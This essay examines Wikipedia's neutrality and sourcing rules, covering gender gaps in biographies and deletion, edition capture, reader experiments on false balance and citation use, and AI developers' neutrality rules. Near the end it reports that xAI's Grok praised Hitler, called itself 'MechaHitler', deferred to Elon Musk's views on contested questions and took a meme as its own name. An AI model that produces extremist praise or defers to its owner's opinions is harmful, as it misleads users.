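About 19% of the biographies on English Wikipedia are of women, and the share is between 17% and 23% in the French, Arabic, Polish, Italian, Russian, German and Spanish editions. These figures don't show how underrepresented women are, because nobody has a complete list of the people who deserve a biography.

One way around this baseline problem is to start from lists compiled by others. For *Gender Bias in Wikipedia and Britannica*, Reagle and Rhue (2011) looked up thousands of names from six sources in both encyclopedias. Wikipedia had better coverage, longer articles and, typically, more articles on women. But relative to Britannica, articles on women were more likely to be missing from Wikipedia than articles on men. In *The Nuance of the Gendergap Statistics*, Reagle complains that people easily misunderstand this finding.

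An invented example shows how Wikipedia can cover more women than Britannica while women make up a larger share of the people it leaves out. A list has 800 men and 200 women. Britannica covers half of each, so it has 100 women, and women are 20% of the people it leaves out. Wikipedia covers 720 of the men and 160 of the women. That is 60 more women than Britannica, but Wikipedia leaves out 80 men and 40 women, so women are a third of the people it leaves out. Everyone on the list had already appeared in some published source, which makes it harder to attribute the whole difference to a lack of sources.

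Wagner, Garcia and colleagues (2015), in *It's a Man's Wikipedia?*, found that many language editions covered women well but portrayed them very differently from men. A follow-up, *Women Through the Glass Ceiling* (2016), tested whether editors set a higher bar for women. It measured each person's notability by the number of language editions with an article on them and the number of Google results for their name. On both measures, the women on Wikipedia were more notable on average than the men, which suggests that the bar was higher for women.

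That inference is weak because an average doesn't show what standard editors apply. If Wikipedia has many articles on obscure male footballers, they will pull down the men's average even if editors apply the same standard to everybody. Huq and Ciampaglia cite a count in which women are about 25% of the living people with biographies but 50% once athletes are left out. In their own data, this would require athletes to make up at least half of all biographies of living people, so the 50% may be too high. But if it is even roughly right, much of the gender gap in biographies of living people comes from how thoroughly the press covers men's sport.

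In 2019 Julia Adams, Hannah Brückner and Cambria Naslund studied sociologists and found that differences in academic notability explained only part of the absence of women and nonwhite sociologists from Wikipedia. Studying one profession keeps footballers out of the comparison. However, Wikipedia's rule doesn't measure academic standing, and colleagues can cite a sociologist often without anyone having written about her.

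### Who gets nominated for deletion

Editors' own decisions are easier to see in deletion nominations. Tripodi (2021), in *Ms. Categorized*, studied 22,174 biographies that editors nominated for deletion between 2017 and 2020. She also interviewed editors and observed "edit-a-thons", events where volunteers write articles about women. Women's biographies were more likely than men's to be nominated, and more likely to be kept after discussion. Tripodi concludes that editors miscategorize notable women as non-notable.

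*Francesca Tripodi on Wikipedia's gender gap*, an interview in the Numlock newsletter, gives monthly figures. Women's share of biographies rose from 16.83% to 18.25% over the period, but their share of nominations for deletion was consistently above 25% and reached 41% in April 2017. With women at 18% of biographies and 25% of nominations, a woman's biography was about one and a half times as likely to be nominated as a man's.

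These figures don't account for the age of the articles. Editors challenge new articles more, and many biographies of women are new, partly because of Women in Red, a volunteer project started in 2015 to write them. Huq and Ciampaglia therefore measured how long each article lasted before it was first nominated for deletion. They followed 1,975,779 biographies, including 390,962 of women, from January 2001 to November 2023. Editors nominated about 5.5% of the women's biographies and 4.0% of the men's. After controlling for whether the subject was alive, dead or historical, and for when the article was created, women's biographies were still nominated at a 26% higher rate.

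Among nominated biographies, editors deleted 45.9% of the women's and 52.4% of the men's. It would be easy to conclude that the discussions put right what the nominators got wrong. But as a share of all the biographies in the data, about 2.4% of the women's ended in deletion after a discussion and about 2.0% of the men's. The discussions narrowed the gap without closing it. (Wikipedia also has quicker forms of deletion, which these figures leave out.)

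Discussions that ended in deletion took longer when the biography was about a woman, perhaps because editors disagreed more. When editors merged a biography into another article, about 20% of the women's biographies went into an article on a man, while fewer than 2% of the men's went into an article on a woman. This comparison involved only about 270 women, but Huq and Ciampaglia could not reproduce the pattern by shuffling the destinations at random.

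Gaps in the sources could still explain part of the 26%. Huq and Ciampaglia didn't control for how many sources each article cited when somebody nominated it. If journalists write less about women, a new article on a woman will tend to have fewer references, and an editor who nominates it may be applying the rule evenly. The higher survival rate counts against this explanation, since it suggests that many of these women had enough coverage. However, women's biographies have organized defenders who watch for nominations and add references. Tripodi called this an exhausting "second level of work", according to Fortune (2021). Some women's articles may have survived because somebody looked harder for sources, and the same search might have saved some of the men's.

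Lemieux, Zhang and Tripodi, in *“Too Soon” to Count?*, come closer to holding the sources constant. They studied academics whose articles editors deleted as "too soon", meaning that the person did not yet have enough independent coverage. Women with a strong presence in search engines were more likely to have their articles deleted for this reason, but men were not. However, search presence is a flawed measure of coverage because results include faculty pages and social media, which don't count towards notability.

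Franziska Martini found that editors on German Wikipedia discussed women's notability at greater length and more contentiously than men's. Worku and colleagues found no systematic bias in deletion decisions between articles that interest men and articles that interest women, though they did not study how articles came to be nominated. Johnson and colleagues call the results on deletion mixed, which seems fair for deletion decisions, but the evidence on nominations is more consistent.

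### How much comes from the sources

In *First Women, Second Sex*, Graells-Garrido, Lalmas and Menczer (2015) compared the language, structured data and links in Wikipedia's biographies of men and women. They attribute some of the differences to the world that Wikipedia documents and others to bias in Wikipedia's content. Missing articles can be divided in the same way. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 men and 1,000 women with equal achievements, the press covers 400 men and 200 women, and editors write articles on 50% of the covered men but only 40% of the covered women. Wikipedia then has articles on 200 men and 80 women. If editors had written about 50% of the covered women too, it would have articles on 100 women, so press coverage accounts for 100 of the 120 missing women and editors' choices for the other 20.

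No researcher has these numbers for real people, because nobody has measured achievement independently of the record. The two causes also have different histories. Women make up 5% to 10% of the available biographies of people born in the 17th and 18th centuries. Few women then held the offices that got people into print, and today's editors cannot supply the missing documents. But editors have also added to the gap. Huq and Ciampaglia found that the extra risk of nomination for deletion for women was larger among historical figures than among the living.

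### Places with few publishers

Geography produces the same kind of gap. Johnson and colleagues note that some language communities have plenty of open-access research and news from a range of viewpoints, while others have few such sources in their own language. The number of volunteers varies just as widely.

Suppose a dam fails in a poor country and two foreign news agencies report it, quoting a minister and an aid organization. Survivors describe on local radio how the operators ignored a crack, but the station keeps no archive. An editor who attributes every claim correctly will give the minister and the aid organization about half the space each and leave out the crack. An editor who lives nearby and reads the regional newspaper may find five more reports and write a very different article, but one abroad probably won't know that the newspaper exists.

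Even if she finds it, she has to persuade other editors that it is reliable. A newspaper can lack a reputation for checking facts just because nobody with a wide readership has written about it. The Perennial sources page won't help much. A study that Johnson and colleagues cite found that only 23% of English Wikipedia's articles used any source on the list, and that the list covered even less of what other language editions cite.

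### One rule in several languages

If sources shape articles, language editions that draw on different newspapers and books should give different accounts, even if their editors are equally careful. For example, the Hebrew edition calls its article on the 1948 war "War of Independence", the usual name in Israel, while the English edition uses "1948 Palestine war". Palestinians call the mass displacement of those years the Nakba, or catastrophe. An Arabic-speaking editor could defend that word the same way a Hebrew-speaking editor would defend "War of Independence", by citing the books and newspapers their readers know. The editors who argued over English Wikipedia's Gaza article could at least read one another's sources.

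Johnson and colleagues report that research on how the English, Hindi and Urdu editions covered another regional conflict found important similarities in how their editors apply the neutrality rule. This suggests editions can disagree without one of them ignoring the rule. To check this for Hebrew and Arabic, a researcher could translate all the sources each edition cites for an event and ask editors of both editions to write from the combined set. If the accounts remained far apart, the available sources would not be the main reason.

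Serbian, Croatian, Bosnian and Montenegrin are about 90% mutually intelligible, so editors of the separate Wikipedias can read largely the same books. Yet from about 2011 a group of nationalists controlled the Croatian edition. They used administrators' powers to block and ban opponents, and ran a network of fake accounts to keep control. The Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions do not appear to have been taken over in this way. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) compares how the four editions governed themselves to try to explain the difference.

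Editors elsewhere had complained about far-right propaganda on the Croatian edition in a 2013 request for comment. Many of the administrators had lost their positions by 2020, largely through volunteers' efforts. In 2021, the Wikimedia Foundation published an assessment by an anonymous outside expert, which compared the takeover to "state capture", in which an organized group takes over public institutions. The expert traced the takeover partly to the 2003 decision to create separate national editions. The expert also saw the failure of the request for comment as a "significant weakness" in how the worldwide community governs itself, The Signpost (2021) reported.

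A shortage of sources can't explain what happened on the Croatian Wikipedia. The people applying the written rule removed everyone who would have objected, and after that the rule had little effect. This limits the finding by Shi and colleagues that politically mixed groups write better articles, because a group stays mixed only if neither side can ban the other.

The contrast with Serbia now looks less clear. On March 30, 2026, the Foundation banned at least six editors of the Serbian edition, including administrators, from all its projects. Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier (2026), in *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias*, report that the edition has more than 704,000 articles and only ten active administrators. Serbian magazines had accused it of nationalist revisionism and of describing anti-corruption protests in the government's terms. The Foundation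 gave no public reasons for the bans, and an experienced editor told the reporters that the six included both supporters and opponents of the government. Without the reasons, the bans are poor evidence that nationalists had captured the edition.

### A common standard

In March 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation announced a working group of editors, trustees, researchers and advisers to explore common neutrality standards across Wikipedia's editions, citing "expanded threats and growing regulation". JPxG, Oltrepier and HaeB (2025), in *WMF to explore "common standards" for NPOV policies*, wrote that it was unclear how the project would affect each edition's autonomy. *Wikipedia is built on a “neutral point of view”* (2025), from the University of Technology Sydney, describes the project as a change for the Foundation, which had mostly stayed out of editorial decisions, and expresses concern about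 the Foundation's new guidance to researchers. In an update to volunteers, the Wikimedia Foundation (2025) said it had published an analysis of the editions' existing policies and would propose a way to study how they handle contentious topics.

The draft standard that Risker presented in June 2026 calls neutrality "not negotiable" and says that neither editors' consensus nor any other policy can override it. That wording would have given critics of the Croatian edition a text to cite, but they already had a good case and needed someone with the power to act on it. In reply to the draft, one editor called it ironic to exempt a rule from consensus when editors would have to apply it by consensus.

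Under the draft, articles should also reflect "the range of knowledge available in reliable published sources". This does not cover unpublished knowledge, so a small edition could comply fully and still have nothing on its country's midwives.

### Should an encyclopedia repair the record?

Many editors would say this is right. An encyclopedia summarizes published knowledge, and if historians have neglected midwives, historians should write about them. Readers have no way to judge an interview that an anonymous editor conducted. If editors accepted unpublished testimony about the midwife, they would also have to accept it about a businessman who wants a flattering biography, or from someone with a grudge against a neighbour. The rule disadvantages people whom the press ignored, but a looser rule would also do harm, much of it to living people.

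This is a strong defence of requiring sources, but it doesn't excuse editors who nominate women's biographies for deletion more readily than men's, or who reject an unfamiliar newspaper without checking its record. It also depends on editors having used the sources that exist. Women in Red helped to raise women's share of biographies from about 15% to 19% while the sourcing rules stayed in place. Part of the gap therefore existed because nobody had looked for sources, and editors could close that part without waiting for historians to publish more.

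Huq and Ciampaglia suggest giving new biographies more time before anyone can nominate them for deletion, and building a tool that helps nominators check for coverage first. Neither change would weaken the demand for sources. They also suggest making the notability guidelines more inclusive, which might weaken it. An edition could also accept a wider range of published material, such as regional newspapers and recorded oral histories that an archive has made public. Editors would then have to decide which archives to trust, and the midwife's biography would still depend on someone having recorded her students while they were alive.

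## Experiments on readers: what attributed claims and citations do to belief and trust

The people who drafted Wikipedia's neutrality policy hoped that attributing views would leave readers freer to make up their own minds. That can work only if readers understand roughly who disagrees and how many people are on each side, and if at least some of them check the sources. Researchers have used news articles to test how well readers judge the state of a dispute, and have used click records from Wikipedia and Google to measure how often people open references.

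### One expert on each side

Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four news articles. Three covered the discredited link between vaccines and autism, and the fourth was about something else. Of the three, one gave claims for and against the link, one only claims for it, and one only claims against it. People who read both sides were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to believe experts were divided. In a companion study with 320 students, *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013), a balanced article also made readers less inclined to vaccinate.

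In the study of 327 people, readers of the balanced article were less certain, and their belief that experts were divided explained this statistically. They may have taken the two sides as a rough sample of medical opinion and adjusted their own views to match. But the articles differed in content as well as balance. Readers of the balanced article also saw claims that vaccines cause autism, which may have worried them whatever they thought about expert opinion.

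Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, avoided this problem by asking people only how far the experts agreed, and by giving everyone the exact figures. In one experiment, 393 people each saw a statement that a panel of economists from leading American universities had voted on. The economists nearly all agreed with two of the four statements, including that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards for cars (93% agreed and 2% disagreed). They were split on the other two, including whether a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs (38% agreed and 36% disagreed). Some participants saw only the percentages, while others also saw a short comment from an economist on each side.

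People who read the comments perceived less agreement on the statements that nearly all the economists supported, even though they had the figures in front of them. They were also less likely to think that the economists agreed enough on those statements to guide government policy. Their ratings of agreement on the split statements hardly changed.

The effect was small. The interaction between comments and level of consensus had a partial eta squared of 0.028, so it accounted for about 3% of the variation in perceived agreement that the other factors left unexplained. One of Koehler's three measures, a prediction of how many of 20 more economists would agree, showed no significant effect by itself.

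Koehler also ran three experiments with film reviews. Participants saw how many positive, mixed and negative reviews each of ten films had received, and estimated its overall score out of 100. Adding excerpts from the best and worst reviews made them distinguish less sharply between the five acclaimed films and the five mediocre ones. The effects were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations, but they look smaller in raw points. People who saw only the counts scored the acclaimed films about 35 points higher than the mediocre ones, and the excerpts narrowed this gap by about 1 point, less than half a point, and 5 points. The effect was largest when participants had to rate each excerpt, which made them pay attention to it. Newspaper readers probably pay more attention to a lively quotation than to a line about how many experts agree, so false balance may have a stronger effect outside the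 laboratory.

Koehler did not test why this happens, but one explanation he suggests is that people often fail to allow for how somebody chose an example. In an older experiment he describes, people who saw an interview with a sadistic prison guard generalized from him to other guards, even when they knew he had been picked for his unusual cruelty. If readers treat quoted experts the same way, a writer can't fix a lopsided selection just by disclosing how she made it.

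Imundo and Rapp (2021) found in three experiments on climate change that reading a contrarian's view lowered people's estimates of how far experts agree, even when the consensus view appeared beside it. The contrarian's expertise made no difference. This counts against one of the main arguments for naming sources, that readers can discount a speaker who doesn't know the subject.

According to Northwestern University, where Rapp works, a statement of where most experts stand reduced the weight that participants gave to people who deny climate change. Koehler's results suggest that such a statement won't remove the effect completely, since his participants had exact percentages and still overestimated the disagreement among experts. He also cites an experiment in which figures did more to offset false balance about vaccines when shown with a photograph of scientists from the majority side.

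Together, these experiments support Wikipedia's rule on due weight more than they support attribution alone. "Most climate scientists say *p*, and a few deny it" attributes both views and shows how common each is.

The evidence is mixed. Koehler reports an earlier experiment in which a disagreeing expert's comment had no reliable effect on how certain the science seemed, and another in which conflicting articles increased perceived uncertainty on one issue and reduced it on a second. He also chose subjects on which few people have strong feelings, whereas someone with a firm opinion on vaccines might ignore an expert she disagrees with.

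### Leaving a dispute open or settling it

Due weight helps readers judge how many experts hold a view, but some disputes are about facts that a reporter could look up. Raymond Pingree, then at Ohio State University, tested what happens when reporters don't check such facts. The university's *Passive News Reports* (2011) describes how 538 students read one of four versions of an invented story about a health care bill. Opponents in the story said the bill would cost far more than the estimated $200 million and duplicated Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes. Two versions only reported these disputes, while the other two added facts that showed which side was right.

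Pingree then asked the students how confident they were that they could generally work out the truth in politics, for example that they could get to the bottom of most political arguments if they tried. Among students interested in health care, those who had read an unresolved version were less confident, which is not what Wikipedia's drafters had hoped for.

Lower confidence isn't always bad, since no reader could have settled the dispute from the unresolved story. However, the questions were about politics in general, and a single article about one bill changed the answers. Pingree speculates that readers who feel this way may lose interest in politics or tolerate dishonest politicians, but he did not test either effect.

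A later experiment by Pingree, Brossard and McLeod (2014), *Effects of journalistic adjudication on factual beliefs*, compared two versions of a story about a protest against a company. Half of the 436 students read only the competing claims. The other half also read three paragraphs in which the reporter assessed the claims against the evidence. These students formed more accurate beliefs, whatever their politics. They also rated the article as more credible and less biased (5.64 against 5.23 on a scale from 0 to 10) and were somewhat more likely to want another story on the subject.

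In the 2014 experiment, the reporter's assessment resolved the dispute but made it seem harder to tell what is true in politics, among students who weren't interested in the subject. In 2011, an unresolved dispute had reduced the confidence of readers who were interested.

The 2014 experiment found no loss of trust, but as the American Press Institute points out, the reporter's assessment upheld some of the company's claims and some of the protesters'. A reporter who upheld only the protesters' claims might well lose the trust of the company's supporters. The story also didn't emphasize conflict between political parties, so the result may not apply to an election or a war.

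A Wikipedia editor who states a disputed fact in Wikipedia's own voice does roughly what Pingree's reporter did, but has to find a reliable source that has already settled the question. The experiments suggest that readers benefit when such a source exists. They are less helpful for disputes like the one over the Gaza article, where the two sides disagree about which evidence counts.

### How often Wikipedia's readers open a reference

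Readers could make up for some of these problems by looking at the sources, but they rarely do. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi, Redi and colleagues, 2020) recorded how readers of English Wikipedia used references over four weeks in spring 2019, leaving out anyone who edited. Only 0.29% of page views led to a click on a reference (0.56% on desktop and 0.13% on mobile). Of the 24 million web addresses that the articles cited, 93% got no clicks that month. Desktop readers can also see a reference by holding the cursor over the footnote number, but they did this on only 1.4% of page views.

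Many of these clicks were probably not attempts to check a claim. Readers clicked more often on short articles (0.68% of views) than on long ones (0.27%), and more often on low-quality articles than on good ones. They were especially likely to click on references about births, deaths and marriages. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that people mostly open references when an article doesn't contain what they want. Articles that editors have fought over for years tend to be long, so their readers may click even less often than average.

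Even at this low rate, a popular article will get about 29 clicks on its references for every 10,000 views, and anyone who clicks can correct a sentence that its source doesn't support. Editors also check references while working on articles, and the study excluded them. Wikipedia's footnotes may therefore protect many readers who never look at them, though less so on obscure pages.

### Citations in AI answers

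Google's users are hardly more likely to open the sources of an AI answer. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview, the summary Google puts above its search results. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to these pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of these visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

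The 1% is a slight undercount, because the researchers counted only the first three sources in each summary. They also can't say that the summaries caused people to click less, since Google may show summaries for questions that need no further reading. But the differences remained after the researchers controlled for the wording of the query and each person's habits.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, watched 12 students use nine chatbots. They asked the students to judge whether each answer was accurate, but the students seldom looked at the references and mostly relied on how plausible the answer sounded. They looked most often with ChatGPT, hovering over about 22% of the references and clicking on about 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with systems whose references were less accurate. Twelve students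 are too few to compare the chatbots.

Citations can affect people who don't open them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a March 2024 experiment in which 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and a separate program then searched Google for pages related to the finished text and attached none, one or five of them as numbered citations. Some participants instead got pages from other people's questions. The citations played no part in producing the answers, so they gave no extra reason to believe the answers.

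Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The increase was less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and the difference between one citation and five was not significant. Ding and colleagues treated the 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

They say that trust rose even when the citations were random, but their figures support this only weakly. With demographic controls, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13, an increase that could easily be chance. It's also unclear why relevant citations raised trust more. Participants saw only a number in brackets unless they hovered over it, so an unchecked random citation looked the same as a relevant one. Participants checked citations in fewer than 10% of the cited answers, and the answers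 whose random citations they checked still had an average trust rating of 7.55, which is too high to explain the gap. The two groups may have differed by chance.

People who checked a citation trusted the answer less. This may be because sceptical people are more likely to check, as Ding and colleagues expected, or because what people saw put them off. Those who checked saw only a web address, so the experiment can't show how they would react to a page that contradicts the answer.

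*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined citation support more directly. Visitors to its website put a question to two anonymous chatbots with web search and voted for the answer they preferred. In more than 12,000 votes, answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, the researchers also had a language model judge whether each cited page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. One standardized step more of either supporting or irrelevant citations went with roughly 30% higher odds of winning (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27, respectively). Contradicting citations showed no significant effect.

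These results are only correlations. Longer answers also tended to win, and they have room for more citations of every kind. Some of the "irrelevant" pages were on a closely related subject, so voters would have noticed the problem only by opening them. Still, if voters had been checking the links, supporting citations should have had a clear advantage over irrelevant ones. Voters did slightly prefer answers that cited community platforms or social media, and slightly dislike those that cited Wikipedia, perhaps because many wanted recent news.

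The effect of showing sources also seems to depend on the type of question. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) compared several ways of explaining an AI answer and found that showing its sources raised trust the most, but only for factual or technical questions. Participants largely ignored the sources for subjective questions. That is a bad sign for attribution, because who makes a claim matters more when the claim is about whether a street should stay closed to cars than when it is about how long the street is.

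### What checking can and cannot reveal

Developers could make checking easier by putting the evidence next to the answer. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked information that an AI system had extracted from documents, using either the full source text, selected passages from it, or an explanation written by a language model. The explanations let people work quickly but made them trust the system too much, so they missed more of its errors. Showing readers the source text is therefore safer than showing them an AI-written explanation.

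A reader who opens every link still can't see which sources the writer left out. To find them, she would have to run her own search, which might lead her back to the same pages. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, observed 20 people using Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser. Citations made Copilot's answers seem more trustworthy but didn't make people feel they needed to check the answers. When people did check facts, they often went to the same sources Copilot had used.

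Attribution therefore leaves less of the judgment to readers than its defenders intend. Readers do respond to information about a dispute, such as where most experts stand or which claim the evidence supports, but the writer has to work that out first. None of these experiments compares the same claim with and without a named source, so none isolates the effect of attribution. Researchers could test its effect by giving two groups the same article about the high street, adding "according to the traders' association" for only one group, and asking both whether the closure hurt the shops and how many people think so.

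Low checking rates are probably a bigger problem for chatbots than for Wikipedia. When one reader in 300 opens a Wikipedia reference and fixes a mistake, later readers benefit. A chatbot writes each answer for one person, so if she doesn't open the links, usually nobody will.

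## Written instructions: what developers and governments tell AI models about sources and sides

Chatbot users rarely check sources, so a lot depends on the developer's instructions to the model. Developers write long documents about how a model should behave and use them in training. They also write system prompts, instructions the model receives before every conversation. A developer can change a system prompt quickly, without retraining the model.

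These documents show what a developer intends, but the model may behave differently. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes its rules as a target, not a claim about how its models behave today. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that its models followed the rules significantly better than its best system did in May 2024, but it still saw "significant room for growth".

### Three companies' rules

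In the first version of its instructions for AI models, the *Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI wrote that rules "simply aren't the right tool" for deciding how an assistant should approach controversial topics. It preferred default behaviours that developers and users could override. Neutrality is still a default in the *Model Spec* (2025), dated October 27, 2025, under the heading "Assume an objective point of view".

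OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates, in December 2025 and on August 18, 2026, but mention no change to that section. The August update clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises, as when someone asks why the road closure ruined the shops before anyone has established that it did.

Anthropic trains its model, Claude, on a document it calls a constitution. Fortune (2026) reported in January on a new version, which Anthropic expects to keep revising. According to Anthropic, Claude uses the constitution to write some of its own training data. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), published in November, sets out what the company wants from Claude on political questions. Anthropic also put these norms in Claude's system prompt, though it warns that the prompt is not foolproof.

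xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, publishes system prompts for its chatbot, Grok. The ones that caused the most trouble date from May and July 2025.

### When to state a claim as fact

Wikipedia editors attribute a claim if it is seriously disputed. OpenAI's rule depends on the kind of question. If a user asks whether the Earth is flat, the model should rely on evidence from reliable sources and emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. If the user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance.

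OpenAI makes an exception for fundamental violations of human rights. If a user asks whether genocide is justified, the model should clearly state that it is wrong. Wikipedia's policy, by contrast, forbids editors to write that in Wikipedia's own voice.

OpenAI also wants a plain answer, without "false neutrality", when no valid opposing perspective exists. Its example is whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. But this rule depends on the word "valid", just as Wikipedia's definition of a fact depends on "serious", and both words are equally open to argument. Wikipedia's editors argued for months over the title of the Gaza article, while a chatbot has to settle the same sort of question in seconds. The question "Is this a genocide?" is partly factual, partly legal and partly moral, so it doesn't fit neatly under either of OpenAI's headings.

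One of the sample answers refers to the "Tiananmen Square protests and massacre" of 1989 in the model's own voice, and adds that China censors discussion of them. This suggests that OpenAI doesn't think a government's efforts to suppress a subject are a reason to attribute the word "massacre" to a source.

Anthropic wants Claude to represent multiple perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus", but doesn't specify whose consensus. On climate change, scientists agree far more than voters do, so whether Claude should present multiple perspectives could depend on which group it considers. Presumably experts should decide an empirical question, but there are no equivalent experts on abortion.

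Claude should also be able to pass the Ideological Turing Test, which means describing each side's views in ways that side would recognize and support. Wikipedia's early policy set a similar standard for describing a dispute.

Anthropic has also trained models to answer so that nobody could identify them as either conservative or liberal. This aim is harder to reconcile with accuracy, because when the evidence on a factual question supports what mostly liberals or mostly conservatives say, an accurate answer will sound partisan. Anthropic asks for factual accuracy too, but its list of norms gives neither aim priority.

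### Attribution without names

The Model Spec allows subjective terms on sensitive topics when the model quotes someone directly or cites specific sources, but OpenAI's sample answers don't always name anyone. The approved answer to a question about whether taxes on the wealthy should go up attributes views to "some proponents" and "opponents". A Wikipedia editor could not write that, or "many people think", because neither identifies who holds the view.

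The tax answer also shows how attributing only some claims can affect a reader. It uses the model's own voice for the claim that higher taxes "can generate significant revenue for public services", but attributes to opponents the claim that such taxes put investment and innovation at risk. The effect is slight because the answer also gives some drawbacks in the model's own voice, but OpenAI wrote it as an example of balance.

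By contrast, when a user asks for average scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, the approved answer cites the College Board's annual report. Hardly anybody disputes those averages, but the citation helps the user check them. The answer to the question about taxes gives the user no names to look up.

### Which sources count, and how much space each view gets

The Model Spec's rule on sources is very close to Wikipedia's policy. Under it, the model should fairly describe significant views, "particularly those supported by reliable sources", with citations when appropriate. But OpenAI doesn't define "reliable" in this rule. Wikipedia's editors have published criteria for reliability and a page of past decisions about particular outlets, and anyone can challenge those decisions in discussions.

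The model should then give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". These two standards can conflict. If 70% of residents believe the closure hurt the shops, but the tax records show no fall in sales, acceptance favours the residents' view and evidence favours the opposite one. OpenAI doesn't specify whose acceptance counts or what to do in such a case. Wikipedia avoids this conflict by ignoring how popular a view is among the general public.

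Weighing evidence also requires the model to do some of what Wikipedia bans as original research. This could be an advantage, because a capable model might detect that several newspapers had copied one agency report, which an editor who only counted newspapers would miss. But the model usually wouldn't have to defend its judgment to anyone, unlike the editor, who would have to justify her count to other editors.

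Anthropic's political norms contain no rule about which sources to cite or about proportion. The company wants Claude to treat opposing political viewpoints with "equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis", which is closer to Larry Sanger's preference for equal space than to due weight. This works well when one user asks for the best case for gun control and another asks for the best case against it, but less well when someone asks what the research found and most of it points one way.

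### Grok's instructions about the media

xAI's rules on sources were much more explicit. According to Fortune (2025), a system prompt from about May 2025 warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. In early July, xAI told it to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". The same update told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect views as long as it could substantiate them.

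On a narrow reading, xAI's line about the media is close to Wikipedia's practice, because an editor should also treat a newspaper's opinion as an opinion. But Wikipedia's editors are supposed to judge sources claim by claim, and to keep a biased source if it gets its facts right. xAI's line applied one presumption to all media, so a careful newspaper would start under the same suspicion as a careless one. The presumption wouldn't cover a politician's press release, since a politician isn't the media.

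In the prompt for Grok 4, which it released that July, xAI also told the model to look for a "distribution of sources representing all parties and stakeholders" on contentious subjects, according to the technology news site The Decoder. In the dispute over the high street, Grok would look for sources representing the traders' association, the council, the residents and perhaps a cycling group. It might leave out an economist who had studied the closure but had no stake in it, or include her as only one of five sources.

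xAI's instruction began with the sides of a dispute, rather than with the reliability of sources, as Wikipedia's editors do. The rule guards against a reliability test removing most of one side's publications by admitting sources because they have an interest in the outcome, whether or not they know much about it. Somebody also has to decide who the parties are.

The Decoder, summarizing a New York Times analysis, reports that Grok praised Adolf Hitler as an effective leader and called itself "MechaHitler" that month after xAI told it to be "politically incorrect". xAI apologized and temporarily withdrew the prompt. On July 11 it told Grok not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", and Grok's shift to the right sped up. Grok had answered on July 8 that there were "potentially infinite" genders, but by July 11 it called that idea "subjective fluff" and claimed that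 there were only two. On July 15 xAI restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

The timing makes it likely that the prompts caused much of the change, but it doesn't show how much the rule about sources contributed. xAI edited several lines within a few days, and permission to be politically incorrect could have changed the answers without affecting which pages Grok read. A chatbot can also answer the same question differently on the same day. To measure the effect of the line about the media, a researcher would have to ask the same questions many times with and without it, keeping everything else the same.

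Grok 4's logs also recorded searches for Elon Musk's views, a source the prompt didn't mention, when it was asked about abortion, free speech and immigration. It didn't search for them when someone asked about the best type of mango. In an explanation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, xAI said that when asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, but that it was made by xAI, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said. xAI added a line requiring answers to come from Grok's own independent analysis.

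A written instruction to consult all parties did not stop Grok from giving special attention to one man. xAI also reported that when users asked Grok for its surname, it searched the web, found a viral meme about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its name. The meme came from Grok's own earlier answers, which had become one of its sources.

### The companies' tests of political bias

Users had complained of bias before the companies published these tests. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school in May, describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in how popular models discussed contentious topics. The researchers could prompt many of the models to take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted. The slant users perceived may not be real, but it is harder to dismiss when members of both parties see it.

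*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, published by OpenAI on October 9, 2025, describes the company's own test. OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. One liberal question is why the country is funding "racist border militarization", and its conservative counterpart begins with the claim that the country is being invaded. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, graded the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased).

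The grader looked for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's political language, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing to answer without a good reason. Checking for the third fault directly tests attribution, because a model avoids it by presenting an opinion as someone else's. This fault was also one of the three that OpenAI found most often.

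Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than the earlier ones. Strongly worded liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones did. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate its standards did not score zero.

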